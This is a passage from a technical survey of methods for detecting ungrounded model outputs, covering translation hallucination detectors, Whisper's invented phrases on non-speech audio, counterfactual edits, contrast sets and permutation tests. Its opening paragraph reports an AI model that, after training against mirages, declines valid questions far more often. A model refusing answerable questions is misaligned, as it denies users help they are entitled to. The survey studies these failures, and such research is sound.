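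The training made the model decline valid questions too often. On the main test, these false abstentions rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across the four seeds, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0%. The versions with the fewest mirages declined most often. With one seed of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model left 44.3% of valid questions unanswered and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Making a trained model slightly less likely to begin a refusal can adjust this balance. For one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

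## Counting repeated outputs: translation and speech, 2018 to 2025

Counting repeated outputs requires only a log of what a system has already produced, whereas removing the input requires running the model again. Machine translation suits the counting test because different sentences usually have different translations. Translation researchers call a translation a "hallucination" when it has little or nothing to do with its source sentence, so a hallucination is an ungrounded output.

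### One inserted word

The first well-known test for such failures, in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), checked whether small changes to a sentence drastically changed its translation, rather than counting repeats. According to *Hallucination*, an undated online summary of the work, the researchers translated German sentences into English and kept those whose translations scored above 0.09 against a human reference. They used an adjusted BLEU score that counts only shared words and shared pairs of neighbouring words. They then inserted one extra token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) and translated the sentence again. They counted a hallucination if the new translation scored 0.01 or lower, so that it had almost no words in common with the old one.

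The researchers could make the model hallucinate on 73% of the sentences when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 48% when it compared several candidate translations. A small Transformer, which uses the design behind today's language models, hallucinated on about 15%. The researchers had hundreds of tokens to try and several places to put them, so the model had many chances to fail on each sentence, and these figures don't mean that ordinary translations go wrong this often.

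This test finds models that are too sensitive to their input, which is the opposite of ignoring it. An extra "the" at the start of a sentence should hardly affect the translation. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) accordingly describes such failures as a lack of robustness. A model that ignored the source completely would give the same translation with or without the extra word, so it would look stable, although in practice the test would leave out its translations because they would not resemble the references.

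The bad translation may still be a default output. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, repeated the test on larger Transformers with 50,000 sentence pairs. They found 1,307 hallucinations after inserting tokens, 623 after misspelling words and 270 after capitalising them. One English sentence said that Republicans Abroad were not holding an election. After a few misspellings, its Chinese translation became a notice that administrators may keep or delete comments under their jurisdiction. This looks like website boilerplate, and the model may well have produced it for other damaged sentences. But the test compares each output only with an earlier translation of the same sentence, so it cannot detect whether the same text recurs across different sentences.

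Researchers disagree about how much the source matters once a translation has gone wrong. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) examined failures caused by damaging the beginning of the translation, and found that the model then largely ignored the source. Xu and colleagues damaged the source instead, and found that it contributed slightly more in total to hallucinations than to good translations. But the contribution came from only a few source words and barely changed from one output word to the next, so a translation can depend on a few words of the source and still be unrelated to its meaning. The two papers used different triggers and different measures, which may explain the disagreement.

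### Training a model to repeat itself

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for causes of both kinds of failure. To explain why one extra word can ruin a translation, they trained ten models on random parts of a dataset. They counted a sentence as memorised if models translated it much better when it had been in their training data than when it had not. They then inserted common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences, and 51 of these produced at least one hallucination, compared with 1 of 100 other sentences. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when they measured memorisation by scoring translations on exact matches.

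Their second experiment is more relevant to repeated outputs. They took about 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences from recorded talks and added 21,000 mismatched pairs from another collection. In each added pair, the target (the supposed translation) had nothing to do with the source. They arranged the mismatches in four ways and trained a separate model on each:

- **Unrelated pairs:** 21,000 different sources, each with a different target.
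- **Shared targets:** 21,000 different sources, with only 21 targets between them.
- **Changing targets:** 21 sources, each appearing 1,000 times with a different target every time.
- **Fixed wrong pairs:** 21 sources, each appearing 1,000 times with the same wrong target.

The researchers tested each model on 21 sentences and labelled the hallucinations by hand. The table gives the results for German to English, with dashes for figures they left out as uninformative.

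| Mismatched pairs in training | Hallucinations, of 21 | Outputs that loop on a phrase | Exact copies of a training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated pairs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared targets | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Changing targets | – | 16 | 0 |
| Fixed wrong pairs | – | – | – |

The model trained on shared targets was tested on 21 sentences that were not in its training data. For 8 of them, it output a sentence copied whole from that data. It translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

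This happens because each training step makes the given target more probable for the given source. If a thousand unrelated sources have the same target, their meaning doesn't predict it, but they do share a style because they all come from the second collection. In the training data, sentences from that collection appear only with wrong targets, so the model can reduce its training error by producing one of the 21 targets whenever a sentence resembles the second collection. Raunak and colleagues describe this in terms of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source, which has to represent different sentences in the same way.

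The other arrangements do not reward this habit. When the wrong pairs were fixed, the model memorised the 21 wrong answers perfectly, with little effect on other sentences. When the targets kept changing, no answer was right more than once, and the model produced loops such as "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades".

BLEU, the usual quality score, barely reflected the failure. On an ordinary test set from the talks, the model without added noise scored 33.65 out of 100, and the one trained on shared targets scored 33.26. The failure appeared on text unlike the talks, as one would expect of a default output. Later explanations of default outputs include causes other than bad training pairs. The size of this effect is also uncertain, because 21 sentences is a very small sample. From English to German, the model trained on shared targets hallucinated on only 2 of the 21, although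 both outputs were exact copies.

### A detector that counts repeats

Labelling by hand was too slow for large collections, so Raunak and colleagues built a detector that needs no reference translations. It works in four steps:

1. Measure how similar each translation is in meaning to its source, using a model that represents sentences from different languages in a common form.
2. Collect the translations in which some four-word phrase repeats at least twice more often than any such phrase does in the source. They call this set F1.
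3. Collect the translations that several different sources share. They call this set F2.
4. From F1 and F2, keep only translations whose similarity to their source is among the lowest 1%.

F2 directly counts how often different inputs produce the same output. The last step is there because different sentences can correctly have the same translation. For example, several German ways of thanking an audience might all be translated as "thank you".

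They used the detector to study translations that become training data. In distillation, a new model learns from an older model's translations. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary text from a future system's output language into its input language to create new training pairs. The researchers distilled the original 160,000 sentences and back-translated another million. The table shows how many translations were in F2 and how many of those remained after the last step. The final column gives 1% of each collection, the most that could remain.

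| Collection | Shared by several sources (F2) | Kept | Most that could be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 1,900 | 41 | about 1,600 |
| Distilled, no added noise | 2,310 | 120 | about 1,600 |
| Distilled, shared targets | 3,090 | 688 | about 1,600 |
| Back-translated, unrelated pairs | 7,592 | 5,009 | 10,000 |
| Back-translated, shared targets | 176,184 | 7,280 | 10,000 |
| Back-translated, changing targets | 67 | 2 | 10,000 |
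| Back-translated, fixed wrong pairs | 65 | 11 | 10,000 |

A raw count is not enough, because the human translations already contained 1,900 repeats, of which the detector kept only 41. The kept count almost tripled when a model trained on this clean data translated the same sentences, and it rose to 688 for the model trained on shared targets. Raunak and colleagues call this amplification, because a fault in the data becomes more common in the translations that the next model learns from.

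The most striking result came from back-translation, where the model trained on shared targets produced 176,184 repeats in a million translations. The detector flagged 7,280 of them, but the others were not necessarily sound, because its last step could flag at most 10,000 translations.

A comparison between the models suggests that nearly all the repeats were wrong. The models trained on changing targets and on fixed wrong pairs produced fewer than 70 repeats each, apparently from the same million sentences, so the sentences themselves gave little reason for translations to be identical. Raunak and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it is probably a better guide to the size of the problem than the number of repeats kept.

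The 1% cut can also mislead in the other direction, because every collection has a lowest 1% by similarity, even one with no bad translations. The concentration of repeats in that 1% is more informative, and it was far higher for the model trained on unrelated pairs than for human translators. Repeats made up 0.8% of the model's back-translations but 50% of the lowest 1%. For the human translations, the shares were 1.2% and about 2.6%.

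Raunak and colleagues manually labeled only the tests on 21 sentences. They did not check the detector's precision by hand, and they call its counts approximate. The detector also missed almost all of the looping translations, because few of them were in the lowest 1%.

Later work on distillation suggests that more varied training data reduces hallucinations. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained new models on several alternative translations of each sentence instead of one. The new models hallucinated less in most language pairs. The exception was English to Bambara, where the original model was especially poor and training on more of its translations increased hallucinations.

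### Checking the detectors against translators

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this detector and several others under more ordinary conditions. They trained a model on German and English sentences without adding noise, and had it translate about 1.3 million clean, unseen sentences. They selected 3,415 translations that at least one detector had ranked as suspicious, and hired professional translators to label them.

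The translators judged 2,048 of the suspect translations correct, found lesser errors in 1,073 and classed only 294 as hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 86 repeated a phrase over and over, 90 were strongly detached from the source and 118 were fully detached.

The rule for repeated targets flagged 47 translations, but only 10 were hallucinations, about 3% of those known. Of the rest, 18 were correct and 19 had lesser errors. The rule for repeated phrases flagged 32 translations, all of them looping hallucinations, but missed the other 54 looping hallucinations.

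Another of their findings, however, suggests that repetition can be a useful sign of hallucination. The 118 fully detached translations contained only 44 distinct texts. At most 43 of those texts can have appeared only once, so at least 75 of the translations shared their wording with another. One text was "The staff were very friendly and helpful", which the model gave as the translation of a sentence about moving into a room, opening the windows and taking a deep breath.

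The rule flagged only 7 of those 118. Unless many of the source sentences were duplicates, the count of repeats must have caught far more, which the low-quality requirement then excluded. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly found that a leading model for estimating translation quality missed almost all of the fully detached hallucinations, and that using it as a second check would have discarded nearly 80% of those found by their best detector. Without the quality requirement, however, the rule also flags good translations of sentences that mean the same thing.

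They also tested whether hallucinations are copies from the training data. Only 4 of the 44 texts were exact copies of a training target, although the others contained long passages that were common in training. The eight copies in the experiment with shared targets may therefore reflect how artificial its noise was. A search for repeats within the output would find more of these failures than a search for copies of training sentences, which would miss most of them.

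The best detector that worked without a reference was the model's own confidence. When a model writes a translation, it assigns a probability to each token given the source and the tokens so far. The detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

(1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source, yₖ is the kth token of the translation and L is the number of tokens. The average log-probability would be about −0.1 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9. If it gave every token a probability of 0.1, the average would be about −2.3 and the translation would look suspicious. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but the operator needs access to them, and a log of finished translations does not contain them.

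In the same year, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, used the model's attention weights instead. Each source token gets a share, and the shares add up to 1. The detector measures how much weight one would have to move to turn one set of shares into another. In its simplest form, the comparison is with equal shares:

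distance = ½ × Σ |share of token i − 1/n|

With four source tokens and all the weight on one of them, the distance is ½ × (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75. If all four have equal weight, it is 0. A high value means the translation drew on very little of the source. Another version compares the weights with those of translations known to be good, which helps detect loops. The final detector combines the two versions.

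The table compares this detector with others on the 3,415 labelled translations. AUC measures how reliably a detector ranks hallucinations above other translations, with 0.5 meaning chance. The false-alarm column gives the share of other translations that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all | False alarms | AUC, fully detached | AUC, strongly detached | AUC, looping |
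|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of source and translation (LaBSE) | 0.917 | 26.9% | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |
| Optimal transport, combined | 0.872 | 47.6% | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| Quality estimate (CometKiwi) | 0.870 | 53.6% | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.930 |
| Average log-probability | 0.834 | 59.0% | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Share of source words with little attention | 0.794 | 72.8% | 0.958 | 0.774 | 0.595 |

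The false-alarm rates would probably be lower in normal use, because some detector had already flagged every translation in this set. The ranking of the detectors is more useful than these rates. A separate model that compares the meaning of the source and the translation did best overall, and it was almost perfect on fully detached translations. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) similarly found that another measure of the source's contribution, based on the translation model's internal workings, was a good detector but sentence similarity was a better one. Raunak and colleagues had also used a similarity score, but only as a cut-off for translations that their counts had already picked out.

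Counting repeats is still useful where none of this is available, because it needs neither a second model nor access to the first. But it can only find failures that recur, and language models often fail at translation in other ways. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) notes that earlier work found their hallucinations to be mostly text in the wrong language, extra text, or failure to translate at all. The sentences that trigger hallucinations also vary by target language. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) identified 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them did so in each of the other target languages.

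Researchers now have far more labelled data for comparing detectors. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated passages.

### Stock phrases in speech recognition

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes writes fluent text when nobody is speaking. These cases are unusually easy to study because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any words Whisper writes are ungrounded.

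In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of noises, natural sounds and silence. They had removed every file whose labels suggested speech, singing or music. Whisper produced text for 121,378 of the recordings (40.3%). "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. The ten most common outputs together accounted for just over half. Others included "subtitles by the amara org community". Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to training on transcripts of videos.

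The outputs included 41,231 distinct texts, all but 1,270 of which appeared only once. A search for exact repeats would therefore have missed a third of the invented transcripts.

The experiment also gives a real example of outputs that depend heavily on the input but are not grounded in it. Barański and colleagues turned off the randomness in Whisper's choice of words, so each recording had one fixed transcript. All the variety among those thousands of texts therefore counts as information about the input, even though none of the texts corresponded to anything anyone had said.

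Much of this dependence came from features that should not matter, such as the length of a recording. In a test with 200 sounds, Whisper produced text for 52% of clips when they lasted 1 second, 12% at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. When it produced text for a shortened or lengthened clip, the words matched those for the original recording less than a third of the time. The sound itself sometimes influenced the text, since animal noises often led to words such as "bark" or "woof".

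Barański and colleagues used the repeated outputs to build a filter. They listed the texts that had appeared more than four times and that a separate language model scored as unlikely in ordinary English. The second condition excluded things people often say, such as "thank you", "okay" and "I'm sorry", but kept "thanks for watching" and the line about subtitles. Software then removes loops from a new transcript and deletes any listed phrases.

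The filter therefore does not remove "Thank you", the most common invention. That phrase and ten other everyday outputs that failed the second condition made up about 39% of all the invented transcripts. A shared phrase that is strong evidence of a default output in a recording of rain can be almost no evidence in a recording of a meeting.

To test the filter, they took short speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before them, after them, or both. None of these sounds had been used to make the list. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% when a transcript contains many added words. In the last column, noise also played over the speech.

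| Method | Sounds around speech | Noise over speech too |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Removing non-speech audio first (SileroVAD) | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Both | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The filter helped a great deal, but removing the non-speech audio before Whisper processed it helped more. Some of the filter's gain must also come from removing loops, which were present in about 70% of the hallucinations detected in the unfiltered transcripts. Barański and colleagues did not test the phrase list separately, so its contribution is unclear. They report that no detected hallucinations remained after filtering, because they counted a hallucination as detected only if it was a loop or a listed phrase, and the filter removes both. The remaining error rate of 17.1% is a better measure of how well the filter worked.

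The filter can also delete real speech. Someone recording a video may well end it with "thanks for watching", and the software would remove those words without checking the audio. The test provides little evidence about this risk because it used only 80 speech recordings, which were not chosen to include phrases from the list. Barański and colleagues warn about false positives and suggest adapting the list to each use. For example, a doctor dictating notes is unlikely to say "subtitles by", so deleting that phrase is fairly safe. They also suggest checking whether the sounds of a suspected phrase match the recording, though this takes more computing. Live systems would have the further problem of setting a threshold for this check.

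The risk matters because invented speech can do harm too. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Koenecke and colleagues that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, and that about 38% of those included potentially harmful or misleading statements. Much of that content would not be on any list of stock phrases.

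More recent methods use the model's internal activity instead of its transcripts. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper's internal activity as it processes a recording helps predict whether it will invent text. Adjusting that activity cut the share of non-speech recordings that produced text from 86.9% to 27.3% for Whisper large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The starting rate is much higher than the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found, so the results are not directly comparable. Because this method does not depend on particular phrases, it can in principle prevent an invented "thank you" without deleting a real one.

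## Changing the input: tests of summaries and reviews, 2020 to 2026

Counting repeats works only if a system fails in the same way more than once. Someone who can run the system again can also change the input and see whether the output changes with it. A counterfactual perturbation is a change to the input that ought to change the output in a known way. If a tester changes the value stated in a contract from $35,000 to $350,000, the value in the output should change to match, and the tester can check this without knowing the contract's real value. Removing the whole input shows whether a model needs it at all, while an edit can show whether the model uses a particular fact.

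Other edits, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, should leave the output unchanged. A test needs both kinds of edit, because a system that always gives the same output passes every edit of this kind, and one that answers at random from a large stock of answers passes nearly every edit that should change the output.

### Undersensitive models

Most early research on altered text looked for models that were too sensitive, as in the translation test that inserted one extra word. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, studied the opposite problem, in which the output does not change when the relevant part of the input does. They tested BERT, an early language model, trained to answer questions about a passage or to indicate that the passage gave no answer. In one passage, the Spanish had renamed Fort Caroline "San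 Mateo". Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, the model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. Asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed, it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

Software changed questions by swapping names for other names of the same type, or words for others of the same part of speech. A change succeeded only if the model repeated its original answer with a higher probability than before. With one swap and up to 32 candidates, the software succeeded on 34% of questions by changing names and on more than 60% by changing other words. Longer searches raised the success rates to more than 50% for names and 95% for other words.

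The software couldn't guarantee that an edited question had a different answer, so Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful edits of each type. They judged 84 of the name swaps valid, meaning the new question had a different answer or none, but only 51 of the word swaps. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense, or still had the same answer, as when "annual" became "every year". If about half of the successful word swaps were valid in the longest searches too, the 95% would fall to roughly 50%. Even that figure would come from trying many edits on each question, so it wouldn't show how often the model ignores part of an ordinary question.

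### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used edits that experts wrote by hand. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test example, whose correct answers usually differ from the original's. One expert changed a film review to say that the film "creates a deep connection" with its audience instead of failing miserably to create one. For most of the paper's ten datasets, each edit took one to three minutes.

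They measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every altered version right. If each set has one positive and one negative review, a model that gives both the same label is right half the time, but its consistency is zero. The table shows four of the ten datasets. The scoring method varies between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Original test | Altered examples | Consistency |
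|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions needing counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| What does a phrase in a sentence modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The bottom row shows sameness across inputs most clearly. The last phrase describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The software almost always gave the same analysis whichever phrase followed "with". Gardner and colleagues doubt that ordinary test sets would have revealed this, because any particular sequence of words, such as "demanded talks with", is rare.

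Researchers who had not written the altered examples answered some of them to check whether they were simply harder. Their scores fell by about one point or less on two datasets, 3.0 on a third and 6.8 on a fourth. The model's score had fallen by 15.1 on the fourth, so added difficulty could explain a good part of that drop, but it explains little of the drops on the others.

Gardner and colleagues also point out that failing a contrast set shows that a model has missed something that matters to the answer, but passing doesn't show that it has taken everything relevant into account. The set contains only a few edits that an expert thought of, and the model may still ignore others.

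### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

A model can answer many questions from what it learned in training, without using the document it was given. The answers may be correct, which makes such ungrounded output hard to notice. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, exposed it by replacing the answer in the document. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, then asked the model whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany".

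They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and sorted its new answers into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. The memorisation ratio compares two of these:

memorisation ratio = original / (original + substitute)

The researchers trained versions of T5, a language model, to answer questions from a passage. One version, trained on questions from web searches, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time and gave the original up to 20% of the time. A version trained on news questions gave the original up to 75% of the time. Both gave the original answer most often on questions from their own training data.

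The ratio leaves out the third group, which was often large. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 0.29. So does a model that gives the original 2% of the time, the substitute 5% and something else 93%, although it is nearly useless. Testers should therefore report all three shares. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may only mean that the model never knew the original answer. Getting the question right from the original passage doesn't rule this out, because the model could have read the answer there. A high ratio is easier to interpret, since the original answer is no longer in the passage.

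Longpre and colleagues also made swaps that should not matter, such as replacing "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", where either name counts as correct. If a model often gives a third answer after such a swap, some of its wrong answers in the main test probably come from the disturbance to the text rather than from a conflict with what it has learned.

How much a model relies on memory depends on its training. In the 2021 experiments, the ratio rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. These models were trained with one retrieved passage per question, and a model may learn to rely on memory if that passage often lacks the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two datasets for a model trained with several passages per question. Longpre and colleagues reduced reliance on memory to negligible levels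 by adding altered passages to the training data. These figures may not hold for the chat models of 2026, which are far larger and trained differently, but an operator can repeat the test on any model with only a list of names and a second run.

Answering "Germany" can be reasonable, because a passage about an American war with Taiwan in 1917 is plainly wrong and a helpful assistant might say so. But if the task is to extract what a document says, the answer should be "Taiwan", perhaps with a warning. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing a substitute as plausible as the original, such as a different contract value.

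### Changing the mix of reviews and trials

With summaries of many documents, a tester can change the input by degrees. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) used Rotten Tomatoes reviews of films that had received mixed reviews. They removed 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and did the same with the negative reviews. Each time, models summarised the remaining reviews, and a separate model scored how positive each summary was.

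They then fitted a straight line to the results:

summary sentiment = a + b × share of positive reviews

The ideal slope, b, is 1, which means the summary becomes more positive at the same rate as the reviews. A system that ignored the reviews would have a slope of 0. With a slope of 0.5, a rise from 20% positive reviews to 80% would raise the summary's sentiment by only 30 points. The human summaries had a slope of 1, presumably measured across films, since the staff had not written new summaries for the reduced sets. The models' slopes were generally lower. Their summaries tended to jump between a negative and a positive tone, and only when the reviews changed a lot.

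The slope alone can miss that pattern. A summariser could write one scathing text, scored 0, for films with mostly negative reviews and one glowing text, scored 1, for all others. Its slope over an even spread of mixtures would be 1.5, steeper than the ideal, even though it had only two outputs. Plotting the points would show that there were only two.

DeYoung and colleagues also report correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a line, regardless of its slope. The table compares the original sets of reviews with the reduced ones.

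| System | Original sets | Reduced sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.677 |
| QT (copies sentences from the reviews) | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| PRIMERA | 0.780 | 0.756 |

GPT-4's correlation on the original sets was higher than the human summaries' 0.836, but it fell by 0.22 on the reduced sets. None of the other 14 systems lost more than 0.05. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original summaries, or that removing strongly worded reviews made the task harder. Their prompt also gave GPT-4 the film's title, so the model could have drawn on the film's reputation, which would help with the real reviews and hurt once half of them had been removed. Rerunning the test without the titles would show whether this was the cause.

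The order of the reviews should make no difference, but when DeYoung and colleagues shuffled them repeatedly, the tone of most systems' summaries varied noticeably, though GPT-4's varied less. Some of the change after removing reviews in the main experiment could therefore be the same random variation. A tester should check that removing reviews changes the output more than shuffling them does.

The medical version of the experiment used summaries of clinical trials from Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that reviews medical evidence. DeYoung and colleagues took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed trials until the combined result changed from a significant treatment effect to no significant effect, or the reverse. Software then judged whether each new summary reported a significant effect. GPT-4's summaries agreed with the statistics 53.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% on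 the full set of reviews.

Some other systems seemed unaffected, and the accuracy of one, PlanSum, rose from 68.3% to 74.1%. A system that always reported no effect could also reach 74.1% if most of the correct results were "no effect". Its F1 score, averaged over the two possible verdicts, would be only 0.43, because it would score zero on the verdict it never gave. PlanSum's average F1 was 0.44, so PlanSum was probably giving nearly the same verdict every time. All these figures are rough, because the software's verdicts matched the statistics only 68.6% of the time even on the human summaries.

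DeYoung and colleagues improved the results by generating five varied summaries and keeping the one that best matched the predicted overall finding. On the original film reviews, this raised PRIMERA's correlation from 0.780 to 0.880. For the medical reviews, the system gave no summary if none of the five matched, which happened 45% of the time with GPT-4.

### Swapping reviews between papers

A tester can also leave every document unchanged and pair it with a different output. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from *Nature* journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. On average, 30.85% of its comments on a *Nature* paper matched a comment by an individual human reviewer, close to the 28.58% overlap between two human reviewers.

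Some advice fits almost any paper, so GPT-4's feedback could have matched a paper's reviews just by being generic. To test this, Liang and colleagues shuffled the feedback among papers from the same journal and category. Generic feedback would have matched the wrong papers' reviews just as well.

| Papers | Feedback with its own paper | Feedback shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* journals | 30.85% | 0.43% |
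| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% |

This is strong evidence that the comments depended on the papers. Shuffling within a category makes the test stricter, because feedback on a physics paper would obviously not match the reviews of a biology paper. But feedback can name the right topic and still make a generic request. GPT-4 was about twice as likely as the human reviewers to ask for experiments on more datasets, and less than a tenth as likely to comment on a paper's novelty. Even if the model asked for more datasets in its feedback on every paper, a request that named the paper's method would no longer match after shuffling.

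In 2026 blandness was still a problem, mostly for small models. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 13 researchers to rate feedback on their own papers. The average score for specificity was 4.42 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash but 2.89 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One researcher found a comment from Qwen3-8B too vague to act on or even judge. Training the small model on comments that authors had accepted and acted on, and then on pairs of better and worse feedback, raised its score to 3.50.

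Mun and colleagues made some of the worse feedback by spoiling good comments in one of five ways, such as making them generic by removing every detail specific to the paper. They asked a language model which way each comment had been spoiled. It was right at least 94% of the time for four of the ways, but only 62.5% for the generic comments. It may have confused these with comments that were merely vague, another of the options. In any case, reading one review alone may not be enough to show that it would fit any paper, whereas trying it on other papers tests this directly.

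### A permutation test with five documents

Liang and colleagues had thousands of papers, but the same idea works with five documents and their summaries. The tester first scores how well every summary matches every document, for instance by counting the dates, amounts and technical terms they share. The tester then adds up the five scores for the true pairs, and does the same for every other way of matching each document with a different summary. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings, including the true one.

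If the summaries had nothing to do with their documents, the true pairing would be no more likely to score best than any of the other 119. The chance that it alone scored best would be 1/120, or about 0.8%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the documents made no difference. If two other pairings scored as well or better, the p-value would be 3/120, or 2.5%. The test doesn't require correct summaries for comparison.

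Repeated outputs raise the lowest possible p-value. If two of the five summaries are identical, exchanging them leaves the total unchanged, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/120. Three identical summaries can be arranged in six ways, so the minimum is 6/120, or 5%. If all five are the same, every pairing gives the same total and the p-value is 1.

A low p-value can show that some summaries depend on their documents, but not that all of them do. A system that gave two of its five documents the same stock summary could still reach a p-value of 2/120, or 1.7%, which most researchers would call significant. To find the summaries that don't depend on their documents, the tester has to check whether each summary matches its own document better than it matches the other four.

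Four documents allow only 24 pairings, so the lowest possible p-value is 4.2%. Ten documents allow more than 3.6 million, so a random sample of pairings is enough. The documents should be of the same kind, such as five maintenance contracts. If one is a contract and another a medical report, a summary could match the right document on type alone.

### Changing one fact and scoring the same summary

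The tests described so far check what a summary contains, so they cannot detect an important fact that it leaves out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for such omissions by changing the fact in the source while keeping the summary fixed.

A language model receives the source and the finished summary, and calculates the summary's average log-probability, ℓ, the same measure that detected hallucinated translations. The tester then replaces one fact in the source and calculates it again:

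Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | edited source)

Δ should be large if the summary states the fact, because changing that fact in the source should make the summary less probable, and close to zero if the summary omits it. Suppose a summary has 20 tokens and its average log-probability per token falls from −1.5 to −1.6. Then Δ is 0.1, its total log-probability falls by 2, and the summary becomes about seven times less probable.

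Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In one pair, the share of primary schools doing well was "nearly three quarters" in one summary and only "a large share" in the other. The researchers changed the fraction in the source to two thirds, one half and one third, and averaged the results. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing summaries with omissions from complete ones, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

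| What changes in the source | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (probability of the summary alone) | 0.581–0.603 |
| The fact, replaced once | 0.713–0.779 |
| The fact, averaged over up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| An edit assigned from another example | 0.533–0.553 |
| The fact, deleted | 0.731–0.787 |
| An unrelated passage, deleted | 0.493–0.527 |
| The fact, after subtracting the effect of rewording | 0.591–0.624 |

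The best method tested that uses only the texts scored 0.640. The score clearly depends on the right part of the source, since unrelated edits and deletions gave results close to chance. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it once, and deletion is simpler because it requires no plausible alternative.

The bottom row is less encouraging because rewording a fact without changing its meaning also made the summaries less probable, and little of the method's advantage remained after subtracting that effect. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source affected the complete summary more than the other summary, as it should. But changing "simple" to "straightforward" altered the scores enough to reverse the order of the two summaries. Much of what the method detects may therefore be shared wording, and a summary that paraphrases a fact could look as if it had left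 the fact out.

The dataset is also small, and 12 of the 80 pairs had faults. For example, some edits missed a second mention of the fact they were meant to change. Without those 12 pairs, the AUC for averaged replacements was still 0.749 to 0.821.

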